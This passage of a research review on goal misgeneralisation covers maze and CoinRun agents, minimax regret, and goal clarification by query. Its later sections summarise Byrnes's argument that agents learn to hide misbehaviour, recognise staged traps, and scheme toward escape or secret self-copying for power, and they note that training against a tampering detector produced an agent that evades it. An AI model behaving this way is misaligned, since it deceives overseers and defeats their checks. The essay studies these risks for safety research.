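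The author then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right-hand corner, where going up is rarely useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. It is hard to explain why removing part of the network would help if the mouse simply wants the corner more than the cheese. The behavior looks more like a habit that went uncorrected because it didn't hurt performance in training. The author guesses that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then began to learn about cheese, and stopped learning once it succeeded every time.

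But the mouse doesn't just go up and right. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a maze without cheese in which the route to the corner began with a move to the left, and the network gave that move a probability of 96%. This was a single maze, but the edits to channel 55 support the same conclusion. Changing one number can lead the mouse through several turns to a new place. A fixed list of preferred directions couldn't do that, because the correct turns depend on the walls.

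Small networks can also plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent with no built-in planner that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The researchers found internal representations of the agent's future moves and showed that altering these plans changed what it did. The agent also played better when it had extra time to compute. However, Sokoban offers no other goal to give the agent, so this work shows planning but not a goal that researchers can change. Researchers could change the mouse's target but haven't shown that it plans in this way.

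The two descriptions may also be more similar than they sound. In the comments on the July 2023 post, a reader said that components which respond to different situations and make different moves more likely are basically what shard theory predicts, and the author agreed. That doesn't settle much, since the critics complain that nobody has precisely defined a shard. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can objectively measure whether a system has goals, even with access to its internal activity, because somebody must first decide what kind of activity counts as having a goal.

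It may be more useful to ask how much an agent can change its behaviour and still reach the same outcome. The mouse can find a new route through an unfamiliar maze, which is more than an ordinary habit. But there is little evidence that it compares outcomes, or that it would find an unusual way to the cheese if the usual ways were blocked. It therefore seems fair to describe where the mouse goes in terms of several goals, and much of how the network gets it there as habit. The case for habits is stronger for the Craftax agent.

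### Cheese and pictures of cheese

None of this work shows a network that represents an object separately from its appearance. The mouse's network cannot do so because its only input is the current image, so channel 55 would respond identically to real cheese and to a picture of cheese with the same pixels. The cheese and its image always appear together in the game, so every experiment so far is consistent with the channel tracking either cheese or a patch of pixels. The feature could be even simpler, like the single colour channel that many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents used to find a yellow line.

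The other agents don't fill this gap. The Craftax agent has a memory, but it receives a symbolic description of its surroundings instead of an image, and nobody tested it with false descriptions. Arghal and colleagues made everything in their grids visible, partly because language models did badly when some of the grid was hidden.

A better test would use an agent with a memory and an object that goes out of sight. Suppose the apricot robot has two cameras. It sees somebody put a photograph of the apricot on its plate in front of the first camera, then sees them through the second camera moving the real apricot to a cupboard. The second camera is then switched off, and the remaining image still shows an apricot on the plate. Researchers could look for activations that track the real apricot's location, then edit them and see whether the robot searches somewhere else. If it did, the robot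 would be using a representation of the apricot that is distinct from the camera image. Researchers would still have to find out whether the robot was looking for the apricot for its own sake or because it needed one to produce the next picture.

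## Training methods meant to instil the intended goal

Researchers can't yet find the goal inside a trained network and replace it, so developers have to rely on training to produce the right one. They can train the agent in more varied situations, give the training process more information about what they want, or use a different kind of reward. Researchers have tested the first two methods in small simulated worlds, but the case for the third is still mostly theoretical.

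### Searching for the levels where the agent fails

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in a few training levels helped, but the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a way to find levels that reveal a proxy goal, even when the proxy isn't known in advance.

Their method relies on regret, which here means the best return that any policy could get in a level minus the return that the agent gets. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return, while minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. With m for a maze and V(π, m) for the expected return of policy π in that maze, the two objectives are

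```
regret(π, m) = max_π′ V(π′, m) − V(π, m)

average return:    max_π  E[ V(π, m) ]          over the usual mix of mazes
minimax regret:    min_π  max_m regret(π, m)    over all available mazes
```

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching some cheese, which is in the top left-hand corner in 99% of the training mazes and somewhere else in the rest. One mouse always goes to that corner. Another looks for the cheese but is a little clumsy, and reaches it 97% of the time wherever the cheese is.

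| Mouse | Average return in training | Regret, cheese in corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks for cheese, clumsily | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The mouse that goes to the corner has the higher average return, because it fails only in rare mazes. The clumsy mouse does better under minimax regret, which judges a policy by its worst maze, however rare that maze is. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the first mouse earns 0 and the second earns 0.97. A mouse that always found the cheese would do best on both measures, but training usually doesn't produce a perfect policy.

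Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this for returns between 0 and 1. Suppose training can end at any policy within ε of the best average return. If the two goals differ in at most a fraction ε of the training levels, one such policy fully pursues the proxy. But a policy within ε of the minimax regret loses at most ε on average on any later mix of the available levels. A perfect policy has zero regret in every level, so a policy within ε of the minimax regret has at most ε in each. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole level. If part of the level is hidden, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens accordingly.

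The method also needs to search for high regret and not just low return. In some mazes, walls may surround the cheese, so every mouse earns 0. Maximising the lowest return couldn't distinguish good mice from bad ones, because they would all have the same worst case. Every mouse has a regret of 0 in such a maze, so the maze doesn't affect which mouse minimax regret selects.

In practice, a second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three gridworlds. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. They varied the share of training mazes that separated the intended goal from the proxy between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10.

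Mice trained on a random sample of mazes pursued the proxy until the share of mazes that separated the goals reached about 10% in the corner and chest games, or 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The strongest combination created new mazes by making small edits to high-regret ones, and used a separate algorithm to calculate the best possible return exactly. It worked in all three games, even when only 1 maze in 100,000 separated the goals. If the edits could also turn an ordinary maze into one that separated the goals, training could succeed without any such mazes in the original supply.

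Nobody can calculate the best possible return exactly in a complicated world. The more practical version estimated regret as the highest return the mouse had ever achieved in a maze minus its current average there. If the mouse has always earned 0 in a maze, this estimate is 0, although the real regret may be 1. The problem was worst in the game with keys and chests, because chests were scarce in the mazes that distinguished between the goals, so the mouse seldom did well there by chance. In this game, the editing method with estimated regret did worse than random sampling.

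Other estimates have their own problems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an earlier method, PAIRED, that trains a helper agent and uses the helper's return minus the main agent's return as the estimate. The program that designed the levels was rewarded for a large difference, so it had an incentive to favour the helper, and the two learned to collude. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favours levels that the agent solves some of the time but hasn't mastered. This could be a poor way to correct a wrong goal, since a mouse that never finds the moved cheese would have no such levels to learn from. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) works on better estimates and notes that the formal guarantee holds when the agent and the adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy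 alone.

Even with exact regret, the method needs a reliable reward in the levels that separate the goals, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose we use it to train the apricot robot with the reward from its camera. In a kitchen with a photograph in the drawer and no real apricots, a robot that wants fruit earns 0 and a robot that wants images earns 1. The fruit robot's regret is 1, so the adversary will keep choosing such kitchens until the robot learns to use the photograph. A better adversary will remove the intended goal more thoroughly.

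### Asking which goal was meant

An agent that has only seen coins at the end of a level has no evidence about whether its designers want it to get coins or to reach the end. It could still work out that both are possible, and ask which they want. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in *CoinRun* with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and recorded the first 50 steps of each, without receiving any reward. ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

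The agent could then show a person one typical image for each candidate and ask which was right. Once the coin was selected, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the reward. It then got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 levels, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary agent. A "prudent" version that received no answer and pursued the average of the two candidates got the coin in 65.4%.

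The agent turned back for a coin in a level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall, so its target had evidently changed. But some of the improvement may come from practice in the new levels, which the ordinary agent didn't get. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it arrived at exactly the two candidates that mattered. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralisation is solvable, but one game with one known ambiguity is limited evidence for that.

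Robots that learn from human demonstrations can also look for gaps in what people have shown them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe that a feature people consistently control, such as how far a cup stays from a laptop, should vary little between demonstrations. If a feature varies widely, the demonstrations may not have specified it, so the robot asks for new ones that focus on it. This method recovered the intended reward better than random questions did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a similar diagnosis to choose pairs of behaviours for a person to compare, and tells the person which features to focus on. Its questions recovered the true reward faster than standard ones in simulation and in a user study. The tabletop tasks had few relevant features, and a mistaken diagnosis leads to the wrong questions.

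This diagnosis would probably miss the problem in CoinRun. Every successful demonstration would end at both the coin and the right-hand wall, so neither feature would vary and nothing would prompt the robot to ask about them. Variation can reveal features that people neglected to demonstrate, but it can't distinguish two features that always appear together in the demonstrations.

Both people who understand the task and language models can detect that kind of ambiguity. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise a mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. They paused training after two thirds of its 75 million steps, gave GPT-4 recordings of the mouse's runs, and asked how the mouse's goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, the answer included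 the fact that the cheese and its location always went together.

They then moved the cheese to random places and recorded 158 more runs. GPT-4 compared about 1,800 pairs of these runs, each in both orders because it tended to prefer whichever run came second. A reward model trained on its answers replaced the original reward for the rest of the mouse's training, which took place in the original mazes. For seven sizes of the region around the corner, the mouse did better in the test mazes than one trained in the ordinary way, and for three others it did about as well. There was no improvement when the cheese had always been in the same place. The improvement was greatest at a medium size, perhaps because the mouse was still flexible enough to change its habits.

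GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes it tried, and none that needed more than three moves. Yet it was right 77% of the time about whether a path reached the cheese, where guessing would give 50%. This is encouraging for people who hope to supervise agents more skilled than themselves. But GPT-4 was told in the prompt that the mouse was supposed to get the cheese, and it received each maze as a grid of numbers with the cheese clearly marked, so it never had to judge from a partial view. In one sample answer it also listed seven other ways the mouse might fail, such as mazes that change over time, but the researchers decided which warning to act on.

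*Inner Alignment via Superpowers* (2022) proposes that the agent run the necessary tests. During training, it would occasionally get extra powers, such as walking through walls, teleporting, moving the coin or rewriting any square of the grid. It would also have an incentive to try things whose reward was uncertain. An agent trained on yellow coins might create a yellow line and earn nothing, then create a red coin and earn a reward, and so learn that the reward comes from coins. Because the agent could get coins directly during training, it might also have less reason to value keys or other things that usually lead to them.

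The proposal describes a gridworld experiment but reports no results. In the comments, one reader pointed out that trainers could apply the same changes to the levels at random. An agent that could always teleport to the coin would also never learn to walk there. The proposers replied that the powers would be available only some of the time. They admitted that the agent might then learn separate goals for when it has the powers and when it doesn't, but hoped that a single goal would be simpler to learn.

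They also recognise that if a proxy earns full reward under every superpower, the reward itself is wrong. This would be true of the apricot robot. If it could conjure objects in front of its camera, it would earn 1 for a real apricot and 1 for a photograph, so it could not learn from its experiments which one the designers wanted.

### Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

Steven Byrnes argues that these efforts use the wrong class of reward. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on an agent's visible actions or the state of the world. He expects such rewards to make capable agents scheme, meaning they cooperate on the surface while looking for a chance to do something terrible without getting caught.

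Byrnes's argument builds on the point that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a robot steals apricots from the neighbours 100 times. Somebody notices 90 of the thefts and gives the robot a reward of −1 for each, while the other 10 earn +1 for the fruit on the plate. A value function with a single concept of theft would learn an average value of −0.8. One that distinguished noticed from unnoticed theft would learn −1 and +1 and predict every reward correctly. Since training reduces prediction errors, it favours the second value function if the robot can tell in advance whether anyone will notice. Byrnes expects a very capable agent to extend that lesson to far larger opportunities, such as secretly copying itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

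A behaviourist reward that depended on the full state could penalise every theft, even unseen ones. The argument therefore works only if the reward misses some misbehaviour. An observation-based reward will miss any misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the observations.

If developers staged fake opportunities to misbehave and punished the agent for taking them, Byrnes thinks the agent would learn to recognise traps. Similarly, a prisoner punished for several escape attempts still wants to leave, and will walk out if a riot leaves the gate open. Byrnes also doesn't expect training to prefer "follow the rules" just because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Game-playing agents already learn rules with exceptions, for example, that Pac-Man's ghosts are dangerous except when they turn blue.

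A commenter raised two objections that seem stronger. The first is that rewards only cover behaviour over a limited period, so training should encourage secret power-seeking only if it pays off within that period. The second is that overseers don't have to be perfect, as long as the agent can't exploit them systematically. Byrnes replied to the first that people plan over much longer periods than they have ever been rewarded for, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. He conceded part of the second, accepting that AI assistants might stop an agent from drifting far towards scheming, but he still expects that the agent would want to escape if it were sure of success. His argument gives good reason to expect agents to learn exceptions to rules. Whether small exceptions would lead to world takeover depends on how agents generalise, and Byrnes supports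 that step mostly with analogies to people.

People are also his main reason for thinking a better kind of reward exists. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he suggests that human reward circuits respond to thoughts as well as to events. If you realise that a confusing remark from an hour ago was a compliment, you feel good now, even though only your thoughts have changed. This requires a form of interpretability, since something in the brain must recognise what the thought is about.

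Byrnes illustrates how this might work with a spider. Genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one that has crawled behind the sofa. If the reward depended only on the detector, you could feel better by closing your eyes. But if the brain trains a predictor whenever the detector fires, and the predictor's output feeds into the reward, the predictor can respond to the idea of a nearby spider even when none is visible. He calls this generalisation upstream of the reward. The predictor must stop learning while the spider is out of sight, or it would soon learn not to respond to hidden spiders.

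Byrnes thinks compassion has the same structure. We learn to recognise other people's feelings when they are in front of us, and we don't unlearn it when they leave. He imagines an omnipotent being who offers to give his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant.

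For the apricot robot, designers could train a predictor on the robot's internal activity, updating it only while somebody checks the plate by hand. The predictor would supply the reward at other times. If it had learned to recognise the robot's belief that there is an apricot on the plate, a photograph would produce no reward, because the robot would know it was a photograph. This resembles Hibbard's plan to reward beliefs instead of observations, except that designers would train the predictor instead of writing it themselves.

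Byrnes doesn't claim to have a working design. If the predictor stops learning, it can't correct its early mistakes, and the result depends on what happened to come first in training. It also has to extend its concepts to situations nobody has checked. If it keeps learning, the agent's desires fit the reward more and more closely, including the reward's errors. He thinks switching off all updates after a while is too crude, but he has no general rule for which ones to pause.

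One reader asked whether the original argument also applies to any imperfect reward on thoughts. An agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity, just as it could learn to hide a theft. Byrnes partly agreed, since the argument applies to some of these rewards, such as rewards for curiosity. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says that nobody knows the right reward function and that, if none exists, that would be useful to know. A comment on that essay argues that no single-number reward, however cleverly designed, is likely to stay safe when a very capable system optimises it heavily.

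Another reader suggested leaving the agent's goals alone and making it averse to risk. Its utility for resources w would be u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), which never exceeds 1, so a 50% chance of taking over the world would have an expected utility of at most 0.5. With α = 1, a guaranteed 0.7 units of resources for cooperating would have slightly more utility. People could therefore secure the agent's cooperation with few resources, whatever else it wanted, as long as it trusted them to deliver. But the agent would have to learn this attitude to risk from training, and keep it when a gamble looked much more attractive than any it had encountered before.

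### Outcomes that developers can't observe

Some of the situations that developers most need to test are too dangerous to create, such as one where an agent could seize control of a power station. Developers could instead train a second model to forecast what the agent would do there, use a classifier to detect misbehaviour in the forecast, and penalise the agent for any that is found. By repeating this with increasingly difficult situations, they might hope to remove the wrong goal without risking an accident.

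The classifier's only input is the forecast. If the forecasting model leaves out the misbehaviour, training will make the agent look good in forecasts but may not change what it would really do. Developers therefore need a model that truthfully reports something they can't observe, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. On this argument, adversarial training could guarantee good behaviour in such situations only if that problem were solved first.

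Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about two goals that lead to the same optimal behaviour in every training situation but to very different behaviour elsewhere. If the training method does not favour some agents over others among those that perform optimally in training, it may produce an agent with the wrong goal. The problem is worse if an evaluator's errors during training follow a pattern that agents can learn, because every agent that performs optimally will then give the answers the evaluator would approve instead of honest ones. This matches Byrnes's worry about theft, at least for agents good enough to learn the pattern.

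Minimax regret training avoids the difficulty in the mazes because the game can create any maze safely and compute the reward from its true state. Adding mazes that separate the goals removes the ambiguity the theorem depends on. The experiments with ACE and GPT-4 also avoid the difficulty, since the person could see the coin and the model could read the cheese's location. Leike's proposal to retrain the policy also works where developers have a reward they can trust.

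In the apricot kitchen, these methods lose that advantage. ACE might produce one candidate reward for fruit and another for images of fruit, but the two pictures it showed a person could be identical. A language model that read only the camera record would have the same problem. For cases where no available situation separates the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work by Trinh and colleagues (2024), in which an agent accepts a penalty to ask an expert whenever its situation looks unfamiliar. But a good photograph of fruit would look familiar to a robot that relies on its camera image, so the robot would not ask.

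The superpowers proposal faces the problem when the agent uses its powers inside its own model of the world, because something has to read that model and judge whether the imagined outcome is good. Byrnes's rewards for thoughts also need a trustworthy reading of the agent's mind. They are meant to provide the missing report, so they can't assume it already exists.

A forecasting model that caught most failures could still improve an agent a good deal. As the commenter said of overseers, though, the agent mustn't be able to exploit the model's errors systematically. Training against a forecast selects for behaviour that the forecast gets wrong, much as training against REALab's tampering detector produced an agent that could evade it.
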